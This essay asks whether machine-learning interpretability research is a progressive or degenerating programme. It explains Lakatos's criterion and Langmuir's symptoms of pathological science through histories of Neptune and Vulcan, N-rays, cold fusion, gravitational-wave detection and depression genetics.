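# Is Interpretability a Progressive or a Degenerating Research Programme?

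## Lakatos's test, Langmuir's symptoms and the terms needed to apply them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks work by studying their internals. Engineers train a network on examples, which produces a mass of numbers that nobody designed or can read directly. Since the early 2010s, researchers have proposed one method after another for reading these numbers, including heat maps over images, descriptions of single neurons, diagrams of small mechanisms, and large dictionaries of internal concepts. Several of these methods looked promising at first, but researchers later corrected them heavily or stopped using them.

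Such a history of repeated corrections could belong to a maturing field or a failing one. Astronomy and chemistry also began with poor instruments and wrong theories, and they improved because people kept finding the mistakes. But research into things that do not exist produces corrections too, and each one can let people go on believing a false claim for a few more years. How can anyone tell which kind of field they are looking at?

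The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a line of research by whether its revisions predict new facts that researchers later confirm. The chemist Irving Langmuir listed symptoms of what he called pathological science, meaning sincere research into an effect that does not exist.

Applying Lakatos's test or Langmuir's symptoms to neural networks requires some vocabulary. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. That number is the neuron's activation for the given input, and a layer's activations are the list of these numbers for all its neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as a wheel in a photograph or French in a text, that researchers take the network to represent, often as a direction in its activations (a pattern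 of highs and lows across many neurons). A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think carry out one computation together, such as comparing two numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. If a probe can tell past-tense from present-tense sentences by the activations alone, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it.

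### Why one failed prediction settles little

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should drop the theory once that observation is made. Lakatos thought this rule would condemn most of the best science. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he claimed that all theories are "born refuted". Newton's contemporaries, for example, knew that his theory did not properly explain the Moon's motion, and they were right to keep it.

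The logic is on their side. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not by themselves imply anything about what an astronomer will see tonight. To get a prediction, the astronomer has to add assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are, how the air bends their light and how the telescope works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) lays out what follows when a prediction fails:

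1. If the theory and all the added assumptions are true, astronomers will observe O.
2. They do not observe O.
3. So the theory or at least one of the added assumptions is false.

The argument does not show which assumption is false, and the observation itself may be wrong, because it rests on theories of its own. Lakatos's example is the English physician William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. But Stas's measurement refuted Prout only on the assumption that a gas chemists can purify no further is a pure element. Ernest Rutherford's school gave up that assumption after 1910. Two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight, and ordinary chlorine is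 a mixture of two such forms, with weights close to 35 and 37.

### Hard core, protective belt and heuristics

Since single theories fail all the time, Lakatos judged research programmes instead. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims that its researchers keep when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, these were the laws of motion and gravitation. The researchers instead change their auxiliary assumptions, which Lakatos called the protective belt. For Newton's followers, these included the optics of the telescope and a theory of how the atmosphere refracts light.

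Two kinds of guidance go with this structure. The negative heuristic is the rule against blaming the core. The positive heuristic guides researchers in developing and revising the programme's auxiliary assumptions. Lakatos thought it the more important of the two because it lets researchers follow a plan instead of chasing the latest anomaly. Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like Sun. His own third law rules that model out, so he let both bodies orbit their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, attracted by the Sun but not by each other, then gave the planets size, then let them spin, and then let them attract one another. Hardly any of these steps were responses to anomalous observations. Newton knew that his early models were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them. A simplified model that its makers expect to discard therefore does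 not count against a programme, provided that they have some idea of what comes next.

All of this could be used to justify stubbornness, so Lakatos needed a way to tell when stubbornness is no longer justified. A programme makes theoretical progress if each revision predicts some new, unexpected fact beyond what it was meant to explain. It makes empirical progress if researchers then confirm at least some of those predictions. A programme is progressive if it does both and degenerating if it doesn't. The 1968 paper requires every revision to add content but allows confirmation to come only occasionally.

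Lakatos's favourite example of a progressive programme, in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), is Newton's. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, at a time when many people took comets for warnings from God, and it returned on schedule after both men had died. Lakatos's favourite example of a degenerating programme is Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised country. When it broke out in Russia, Marxism's defenders explained why after the event. Lakatos was not a neutral judge of Marxism, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific.

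The verdicts are provisional, because they compare the records of rival programmes up to a given date. A programme loses when a rival explains everything it explained and predicts more. Lakatos asked for patience with young programmes, which may need decades before they predict anything. He also thought it honest to keep working in a degenerating programme, as long as everyone kept a public record of how it and its rivals were doing. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a test with no time limit rules nothing out. A verdict from 1974 shows why caution is needed. Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditary rival. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme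 moved ahead.

### Three kinds of ad hoc change

An ad hoc change is usually a revision that saves a theory from a failed prediction without adding new confirmed content. Lakatos, drawing on work with his colleague Elie Zahar, also applied the term to some revisions that do add such content, and he distinguished three ways a revision can be ad hoc.

The plainest kind of ad hoc revision adds no new content. Lakatos imagined someone who rescues Newton's theory by declaring that all bodies obey its laws except for seventeen anomalous ones. The revised theory makes no new predictions, and it predicts less about those seventeen bodies. Redefining a word to exclude a counterexample has the same effect.

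A revision can also make new predictions, none of which has come true. Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory of radiation in 1924 that made several, and experiments contradicted all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Zahar's definition of this category covers both predictions that failed and predictions that nobody has yet tested. The two call for different responses, so the category needs care. Wolfgang Pauli suggested the neutrino in 1930 to save the conservation of energy in radioactive decay. Some philosophers have classed his suggestion as an ad hoc rescue, but physicists detected the particle in 1956.

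The subtlest kind of degeneration is a revision that makes a new and correct prediction but has no connection with the programme's own heuristic. Greek astronomers worked on the principle that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. To match the observed motions, Ptolemy introduced the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks uniform, though it does not look uniform from the centre of its circle. The equant improved the fit by abandoning the principle that had guided the programme from the start. Lakatos counted such patchwork as degeneration even when it produced correct predictions. This standard is severe, and its application is open to dispute because researchers seldom write down their heuristic in advance, so someone has to decide later what it was.

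### What counts as a novel prediction

The test depends on the meaning of "new", which philosophers dispute. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes distinguishes three main accounts.

On the temporal account, which Lakatos held at first, a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This is easy to check but gives odd results. It gives Albert Einstein no credit for explaining in 1915 why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, because astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century. Physicists rightly counted the explanation heavily in his favour. The temporal account also implies that Copernicus's programme had no confirmed novel fact until telescopes showed the phases of Venus, more than sixty years after his book came out.

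Zahar proposed instead that a fact is novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. Mercury's orbit then counts as novel for Einstein's theory, because he was trying to solve other problems. The backward loops that planets trace across the sky also count as novel for Copernicus's theory, because they follow directly from the idea that the Earth and the other planets move round the Sun, whereas astronomers using Ptolemy's model had to adjust it to reproduce them. Lakatos accepted Zahar's amendment.

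Discounting a fact because the theorist used it to build the theory seems to make the strength of evidence depend on biography. If two people reached the same theory by different routes, and only one of them used a certain fact on the way, the fact would support the theory for one and not for the other. Alan Musgrave thought this absurd. Even the textbook case, Mercury's motion as evidence for general relativity, is not clear-cut, since Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had calculated that motion from an earlier version of the theory in 1913 and got the wrong figure.

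Musgrave preferred to compare theories, counting a fact as support for a theory if the best current rival does not also imply that fact. This fits the way scientists argue, but Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, objects that it confuses whether a fact supports a theory with whether it helps us choose between theories. Newton's physics and Einstein's both imply, without special adjustments, the slow wobble of the Earth's axis called the precession of the equinoxes. On Musgrave's account, the wobble would have stopped supporting Newton's theory as soon as Einstein published, although neither the theory nor the wobble had changed. Worrall more sensibly concludes that the wobble supports both theories and therefore does not help us choose between them. He defends a version of the view that support depends on how a theory was built, and argues that this concerns the logic of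 the support, not the scientist's state of mind.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both rejected the distinction, holding that evidence has the same value whether it arrived before the theory or after. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that the order does matter. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost anyone would bet more on the second person's guess about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable way of making them. Colin Howson countered with a case in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The data support this hypothesis very well,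 even though it was derived from them.

Maher's example and Howson's are compatible if what matters is how much freedom someone has to fit a hypothesis to the data. In the urn example there is one number to estimate and hardly any freedom, while a person who can write down any sequence can match any 99 tosses. So for a practical appraisal it helps to ask how many choices researchers could have made differently after seeing the result. It also helps to record the competing senses of novelty separately. In a broad sense, a prediction is novel if the result was unexpected given rival theories and common opinion, or if nobody used the result to build the theory.

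### Why expectation matters, in numbers

A little probability shows how much the expectations of rivals can matter. Odds are the probability that a theory is true divided by the probability that it is not. New evidence changes them by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if a rival is true)

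In an invented example, a result has a probability of 0.9 under a theory and 0.1 under its rivals. If the result occurs, the theory's odds rise by a factor of 9. If its probability under the rivals were 0.8, the odds would rise by a factor of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. For someone who initially gave the theory a one-in-five chance, the surprising result raises its probability to about 69 per cent, and the expected one to about 22 per cent. It would take nineteen independent results of the expected kind to raise the odds as much as one surprising result, so a long list of confirmations can be very weak evidence.

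A failed prediction lowers a theory's odds more if the prediction was bold. The odds fall to a ninth of their previous value in the first case (0.1 ÷ 0.9) and to half in the second (0.1 ÷ 0.2).

The same arithmetic explains why people distrust theories built to fit the data. If researchers could have found a version of their theory to match whatever the experiment showed, a match was about equally likely whether or not the theory is true. The ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, so the match barely changes the odds.

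Lakatos did not argue this way. He agreed with Popper that every general theory has a probability of zero on any evidence, and he conceded that he therefore needed another principle to connect a programme's successes with the truth of its claims. Anyone willing to assign probabilities can use likelihood ratios to make that connection. But once a result is known, its probability is 1 on every theory, so one has to ask what probability it would have had for someone who knew everything except that result. Worrall doubts that this question has a clear meaning. The problem does not arise for a prediction recorded before the experiment, which is one practical reason to care about when predictions were made.

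### Neptune and Vulcan

In his lectures Lakatos used to tell a story about an imaginary planet that strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian astronomer keeps Newton's theory and proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first. If telescopes do not find it, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. If a satellite finds no cloud, he proposes that the satellite's instruments are at fault. Lakatos approved because each proposal predicts something that somebody can check. Real astronomers have twice proposed an unseen planet to explain why a known one strayed from its calculated path.

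By the 1840s astronomers could not reconcile the observed positions of Uranus, then the outermost known planet, with Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge separately assumed that an unknown planet lay beyond Uranus and calculated its position. On 23 September 1846, the first night of his search, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him. If an undiscovered planet could have been anywhere along the band of sky where planets move, the chance of its lying that close to a given point was roughly 1 in 180. The success was not complete, because Le Verrier's orbit for Neptune was about a fifth too large. But no other theory of the time would have led anyone to look for the planet, and Lakatos listed the discovery among the supreme examples of a programme's progress.

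In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was moving forward faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Later work put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies lay between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun's face, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. For decades observers searched for it during eclipses and at the times when it should have passed in front of the Sun. A few reported sightings, but none were confirmed.

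The same man made both repairs, and they had the same form. Each kept the hard core, changed an assumption in the belt (the list of planets), followed the programme's heuristic and predicted a new body that anyone with a telescope could look for. Because each added this new content, neither was ad hoc in that sense. In 1859 Vulcan was if anything more believable than Neptune had been, because the discovery of Neptune had shown that such reasoning works. The repairs differ only in the result of the search. The Uranus repair became empirical progress, while the Mercury repair joined the revisions whose new content nobody could confirm.

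Lakatos thought astronomers were right not to abandon Newton's theory over Mercury. They tried other repairs. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that gravity would give Mercury the observed motion if it weakened with distance very slightly faster than the inverse square law says. His proposal changed the hard core, and later work on the Moon's motion ruled it out. Mercury became decisive evidence against Newton's theory only once there was a better theory for it to support. In November 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity, and at an eclipse four years later astronomers confirmed the theory's prediction that the Sun bends starlight.

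### Langmuir's six symptoms

Langmuir set out his list in a talk at General Electric's research laboratory in 1953. He had gone through several episodes in which competent scientists reported effects that turned out not to exist, among them the N-rays of 1903, and he thought that they had the same features in common. In paraphrase:

1. The supposed cause is so weak that observers can barely detect it, and the effect stays about the same size when the cause grows stronger or weaker.
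2. The effect is itself close to the limit of detection, or it takes a very large number of measurements to show it because the statistical significance is so low.
3. Those who report the effect claim great accuracy.
4. They put forward fantastic theories that go against experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses made up on the spur of the moment.
6. Support climbs until it is somewhere near half as common as criticism or on a level with it, and afterwards dwindles to nothing.

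Langmuir's symptoms concern a claimed effect and the people who defend it. They can apply to a single claim a few months old, whereas Lakatos's criterion needs a series of theories. They are also meant to help judge whether there is an effect to explain, which Lakatos's criterion does not address. A programme can degenerate even when the things it studies are real, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. A real effect can also show some of the symptoms. Copernicus's system implied that the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones as the Earth goes round the Sun, but for almost three centuries nobody could detect the shift, because it was too small for any instrument before 1838.

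Langmuir gave no rule for how many symptoms make a diagnosis, and some are more useful than others. The rise and fall of support is visible only afterwards, and a real effect can lose supporters simply because fashions change. Excuses made on the spur of the moment are the same thing as Lakatos's contentless revisions, but Langmuir judged them by how the defenders behaved and Lakatos by what the revisions predicted. The first symptom is the most useful because anyone can turn it into an experiment by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect follows. This is unusually easy with a neural network, because the explanation is supposed to depend on what the network learned, and researchers can scramble that with a few lines of code.

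### Five questions for each case

Lakatos wrote about programmes that ran for decades or centuries, whose cores historians could identify in retrospect. Most claims in interpretability are a few years old and concern one method or one network. To apply his criterion to claims this small, one can ask the same five questions about each case.

1. What did researchers predict, and when? A prediction on record before the experiment is worth more than an interpretation that came after it, and the date also shows how much freedom the researchers had to adjust.
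2. Did others expect otherwise? The others may be defenders of a rival theory, but in interpretability they are often people who think that a simpler method would do as well. If they expected the same result, it tells the two sides apart very little.
3. What did the researchers find? This includes the size of the effect and whether it varied with its supposed cause, which is where Langmuir's symptoms come in.
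4. What did they then change? The change may have touched the hard core, an assumption in the protective belt, or only the meaning of a word.
5. Did the change predict something new, and has anyone confirmed it? "Not yet tested" and "tested and failed" are separate answers. Vulcan was in the first position in 1859 and in the second by the end of the century.

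## Four fields that met false results: two that collapsed and two that matured

Vulcan was one failed repair in a programme that had long been successful. Sometimes a false result comes at the start of a line of research, before it has had any success. Research on N-rays and cold fusion started this way and never recovered. The search for gravitational waves and the genetics of depression began almost as badly, but both now produce findings that other researchers can confirm. Historians already know how these four cases ended, which makes them useful for trying out Lakatos's test and Langmuir's symptoms.

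### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years before, and many physicists expected more discoveries like his. Blondlot detected his rays by eye, watching a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint in a dark room that seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, colleagues soon reported that the rays passed through metal but not water, that a brick could store them, and that frogs, rabbits and the human brain gave them off. The Spectator (1907) reported 176 original papers on the rays between 1903 and 1906.

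Many physicists who tried the experiments saw nothing, and believers replied that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough. In 1904 Robert Wood, an optics specialist from Johns Hopkins University, went to see for himself. He described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*

In the main demonstration, an aluminium prism was supposed to bend the rays and spread them into a spectrum. The experimenter moved a thin line of phosphorescent paint across the spectrum and reported where it brightened, claiming to be accurate to within a tenth of a millimetre. Wood asked how a beam from a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide could show such fine detail, and his hosts called this one of the rays' inexplicable properties. He then removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter went on finding the bright points in the same places.

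Wood also asked his hosts to tell from the screen whether he had set the prism facing left or right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. In another test, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood, which was not supposed to emit N-rays, and the observer saw the clock just as well.

N-rays fit most of Langmuir's symptoms. The effect did not depend on its supposed cause, since observers still reported it after Wood removed the prism and, as Langmuir told the story, ten bricks produced no stronger an effect than one. The effect was barely visible, yet its discoverers claimed to measure it with great precision, and they had an excuse for every failure. Within months of Wood's letter, hardly anyone outside Nancy believed in the rays. But Langmuir drew up his list partly from the N-ray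 case, so this fit is not evidence that the list can identify false results.

Lakatos's test does worse than one might expect, because it would have counted N-ray research as progressive. For about a year, the researchers kept predicting new facts (that the rays would bend in a prism, or that nerves would emit them) and confirming them. But every confirmation came from the same observers looking at the same faint glow, and Lakatos's test takes confirmations as given. Before applying it, somebody has to check that the researchers' method can return a negative answer. Wood did this by removing the prism, and interpretability researchers can do it by scrambling a network's weights.

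Wood proposed a better experiment in his letter. Since water was supposed to block the rays, he suggested using two identical sealed aluminium screens, one with wet paper inside and one with dry. An assistant would choose the screen, and the person taking the photographs would not know which it was. He thought a day of such trials would settle the matter. Blondlot later declined a similar test that a French journal proposed and went on studying N-rays for years.

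### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used an electrode made of palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen, to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. The cell gave off more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could supply, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. The equipment was cheap, and within hours laboratories around the world were trying to repeat the experiment.

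Physicists could calculate how many neutrons such a cell should emit. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they yield either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, about equally often. The neutron reaction releases 3.27 million electronvolts. At that energy, each watt of heat requires about 1.9 trillion reactions a second. If half of them produced a neutron, the cell would emit close to a trillion neutrons a second per watt, enough to endanger anyone nearby. Pons and Fleischmann had reported about a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report requested by the US Secretary of Energy.

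Most attempts to reproduce the heat also failed. Of the 18 experiments in the panel's review, 13 found no excess heat, according to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). Most of the positive results came from open cells, where gas escapes and the experimenter has to assume that none of it recombines and releases heat on the way out. Sandia National Laboratories ran cells of the Utah type for up to 45 days without finding heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989). Sandia's neutron counters produced unexpected false positives, both single counts and bursts, which may explain why some other laboratories reported neutrons.

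Defenders could attribute the failures to the wrong batch of palladium, an electrode of the wrong size, too little current, or an experiment stopped too soon. Any of these explanations could have been true. But as the Energy Research Advisory Board pointed out, even the strongest proponents said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any careful negative experiment as one that had happened not to work. The panel found the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive and advised against a special research programme, though it was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments.

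Fifteen years later a group of cold fusion researchers persuaded the department to look again. By then they had revised their theory and argued that deuterium in palladium fuses almost entirely into helium-4, which happens in only about one in ten million fusions in ordinary experiments. They said the energy heats the metal instead of being released as a gamma ray. Peter Hagelstein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the group, suggested that the nuclei exchange vibrations with the surrounding palladium atoms. Before the review, MIT Technology Review described his theory as just reaching the stage of testable predictions.

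The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises the opinions of 18 reviewers. They split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented on whether nuclear reactions were responsible found the evidence inconclusive, one found it convincing and the rest were somewhat convinced. Most reviewers, including some who believed in the excess power, said that experimenters could not repeat the effect reliably and that it had not grown in over a decade of work. The reviewers' conclusions were much the same as those of the 1989 panel.

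None of them used Lakatos's terms, but the terms fit the case fairly well. The revised theory did predict that heat and helium would appear together in a fixed proportion. Researchers had detected helium in five of sixteen cells that they said were producing heat, but the helium was usually just above the background level. Air contains helium, so a small leak could produce the same reading. The theory also allowed for the absence of neutrons and gamma rays, the products hardest to mistake for something else. By 2004 the programme had dropped its most testable prediction and had little evidence for the new one. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported that it had found no sign of cold fusion in several years of further experiments.

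Cold fusion came long after Langmuir's talk, so it tests his symptoms more fairly than N-rays did. The small, unreliable effect and the ready excuses match, but the last symptom matches only in part. Most physicists lost interest within a year, yet in 2004 Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion* estimated that perhaps several hundred researchers worldwide were still working on it.

### Weber's bars and LIGO

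General relativity implies that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space as they pass. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders about a metre and a half long and weighing more than a tonne. A strong enough wave would make such a bar vibrate faintly, but so would heat, traffic and electrical noise. Weber therefore placed a second detector near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when both bars jumped at once. In 1969 he announced that he had found such moments, and the next year he reported that they came more often when the bars were well placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy.

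Two noisy detectors will sometimes register a signal at the same time by chance. Weber estimated how often this happened by shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's and counting the coincidences again. No wave could cause a coincidence between readings taken minutes apart, so any that remained after the shift had to be due to chance. It was a good control, and his successors still use it.

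The first objection was that, if the waves came from the galactic centre, the galaxy had to be turning roughly a thousand times the Sun's mass into gravitational waves every year, far more than astronomers could accept. Other groups then built their own bars. By about 1975, researchers at IBM and Bell Laboratories and in Moscow, Munich and Glasgow had looked for Weber's signals, some with more sensitive equipment, and found none.

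Critics also found mistakes in Weber's analysis. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found a programming error that had produced false coincidences. Weber had also reported coincidences between his bar and the one in Rochester, but the two records used different time zones, so he had been matching readings taken more than four hours apart. He had still found an excess, which was about as damaging as the missing prism. Richard Garwin of IBM, who later sat on the cold fusion panel, used a computer simulation to show that adjusting the detection threshold after seeing the data can produce an apparent signal from pure noise.

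Weber replied that his data processing picked up signals that the other groups' method missed. The other groups tested this by feeding artificial pulses of known strength into the bars, and their method found the pulses more reliably than his did. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble the pulses. In the 1980s he proposed a new theory in which his bars were vastly more sensitive than anyone had calculated. He defended his results until his death in 2000.

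His claims showed at least three of Langmuir's symptoms: a barely detectable effect, excuses in response to criticism, and support that grew and then faded. But the search continued. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two collapsed stars orbiting each other, and within a few years astronomers found that the orbit was shrinking at the rate general relativity predicts for a system losing energy to gravitational waves. After that, few physicists doubted that the waves existed.

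LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. Each uses lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A typical gravitational wave changes those lengths by a few thousandths of the width of a proton. Because the effect is so small, and because everyone remembered Weber's history, the LIGO team wanted to test its own judgement. It let a few members secretly fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. Those members kept a record of what they had done, which the others could not see.

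In 2007 the analysts noticed one of these blind injections but judged it too weak to announce. In September 2010 they found a much clearer signal, apparently from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, and nicknamed it the Big Dog. They calculated that noise would imitate it only about once in 7,000 years, spent months checking it and drafted a paper. In March 2011, with several hundred people watching, the organisers opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. LIGO's organisers had supplied a real cause to test whether the analysts would find it and what they would then say about it, whereas Wood had tested whether observers would still report an effect after he removed its supposed cause.

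On 14 September 2015, a signal reached LIGO's two upgraded detectors seven milliseconds apart. Its shape matched general relativity's prediction for the merger of two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses. The team first made sure that nobody had injected the signal. They then estimated, using Weber's trick of shifting one record in time, that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years. LIGO and its partner observatories have since catalogued more than 200 events. In January 2025, with quieter detectors, they recorded a merger of two similar black holes about three times as clearly as the first.

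### Candidate genes for depression

Depression runs in families, and twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37 per cent of the variation in people's risk. When reading DNA was expensive, researchers looking for those genes picked a few that seemed biologically plausible and checked whether some version of them was more common in depressed people. They often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants act on.

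The literature grew fast. According to the 2014 review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. The findings seldom agreed. One team pooled 39 studies of a common variant of the serotonin transporter gene and found that the variant raised the odds of depression by about 9 per cent, a statistically significant result. Another team pooled 14 studies of the same variant and found no significant effect.

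The review lists 26 genes for which researchers had pooled the results of studies. Seven of the pooled results were statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone should produce one or two. So either some of the genes really mattered, or journals and researchers had favoured positive results.

A much-cited 2003 study of young New Zealanders had offered a reason why the direct effects were so hard to find. Its data suggested that the serotonin transporter variant raised the risk of depression mainly in people who had lived through stressful events. This revision added new content because it specified an effect that other researchers could look for and the people in whom they should find it. Their tests had mixed results.

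In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten studies of depression. They preregistered their main analyses and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the favoured variants affected depression, either directly or in combination with stress or other environmental factors. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

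One possible defence was that such large samples measure depression crudely, often with a few questions, whereas the older studies had used careful interviews. This is a claim about the protective belt, and researchers could check it. Border and colleagues calculated that poor measurement was unlikely to explain their results. Later studies also count against this defence, because they find largely the same genetic influences whether they define depression by interview, medical record, questionnaire or people's own reports. The candidate approach has not quite disappeared. In 2026 the review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* assessed studies of single genes and exercise, many of which had modest samples and much freedom in the analysis.

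Genome-wide association studies replaced that approach. Instead of guessing which genes matter, researchers compare people with and without a condition at sites all along the genome. This amounts to about a million independent tests, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce some 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept an association only if its *p*-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study to about one in twenty.

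At first no variants passed. A 2013 study with about 9,000 depressed participants found none, and two years later the review *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* concluded that genome-wide studies, like the candidate studies before them, had not clearly identified any risk variants. Geneticists said they needed larger samples. If depression depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, a sample of 9,000 would miss almost all of them.

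Larger samples did produce results. In 2018 an international consortium reported 44 regions of the genome associated with depression. The next year a study led by David Howard found 102 associated variants, 87 of which replicated in a separate sample of 1.3 million people. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression to more than four million without it, and placed its 697 associations in 635 regions, 293 of them new.

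Of the 570 regions that the 2025 study found in people of European descent, 77 dropped below the threshold when the researchers added people of other ancestries. Some of those may have been false, and others may matter more in one population than another. To test whether the results predict depression, the team combined them into a score and applied it to groups of people they had not used to build it. Among people of European descent, the score accounted for 5.8 per cent of the variation in risk. That is too little to diagnose anyone, but the tenth of people with the highest scores had almost five times the odds of depression of the tenth with the lowest. In the largest group of African descent, the score did not predict depression.

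The gene with the strongest evidence in one of the study's main analyses was *DRD2*, which codes for a dopamine receptor. Candidate-gene researchers had always been interested in the dopamine system, so their biological reasoning was not absurd, but their samples were too small to tell good guesses from bad ones.

### What separated the four

| | Confirmed theory behind the search | Better instruments or larger samples | Critics' controls |
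|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | None | Effect vanished in blind trials | Blondlot never adopted them |
| Cold fusion | None, and nuclear physics counted against it | Effect did not grow | Better heat measurements, but reviewers still faulted the controls |
| Gravitational waves | General relativity | Weber's signals vanished and much weaker ones appeared | Standard practice |
| Genetics of depression | Heritability, but no theory of which genes | Candidate effects vanished and many small ones appeared | Standard practice |

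The first column needs careful reading, because a sound theory can justify a search without supporting anything the searchers have found so far. General relativity gave physicists good reason to look for gravitational waves, but it also made the waves Weber reported hard to believe, because they would have carried far too much energy. Twin studies showed that there were genes to find but gave no reason to favour the serotonin transporter over any other gene.

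In both of the fields that matured, the true effects were much smaller than first reported. LIGO's first signal was at least ten thousand times too weak for Weber's bars to register. This is to be expected when early instruments are poor. If only a large effect can stand out from the noise, the first reported result is either a large effect or a fluke, and large effects are rare. So when better methods overturn an early claim, the effect may still exist on a smaller scale. In the two fields that collapsed, N-rays and cold fusion, no smaller effect was found.

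The third column is the easiest to fill in while a dispute is still going on. Ronald Drever, whose Glasgow group had failed to confirm Weber, became one of LIGO's founders, and the injected pulses that physicists had used against Weber became a routine check on their own work. Geneticists began requiring the strict threshold and the independent sample for publication. Such controls let researchers find out whether their field is the kind that collapses or the kind that matures, but they do not guarantee success. If Blondlot had accepted blind trials, the study of N-rays would have ended sooner.

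### Claims, fields and hindsight

Langmuir's symptoms were an accurate guide to Weber's signals but would have been misleading about gravitational-wave astronomy, because they concern particular claims. A field also has a question, instruments and people who disagree with one another, all of which can outlast any one claim. The distinction between claim and field hardly matters for N-rays, because no question remained once the rays were discredited.

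A field can also contain more than one research programme in Lakatos's sense. Candidate-gene researchers and genome-wide researchers both wanted to explain how depression is inherited. The first programme degenerated as its revisions made new predictions that failed in large samples, while the second made predictions that came true. A verdict on "the genetics of depression" in 2010 would have treated the two as one programme.

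Interpretability starts out closer to genetics than to N-rays. A trained network's answers depend on its weights, so there is certainly something inside it to explain, just as twin studies show that there is something to inherit. This doesn't show that any particular method of explaining it works, or that people can understand the true explanation. The field could succeed even after many of its best-known claims have failed, or its claims could keep failing.

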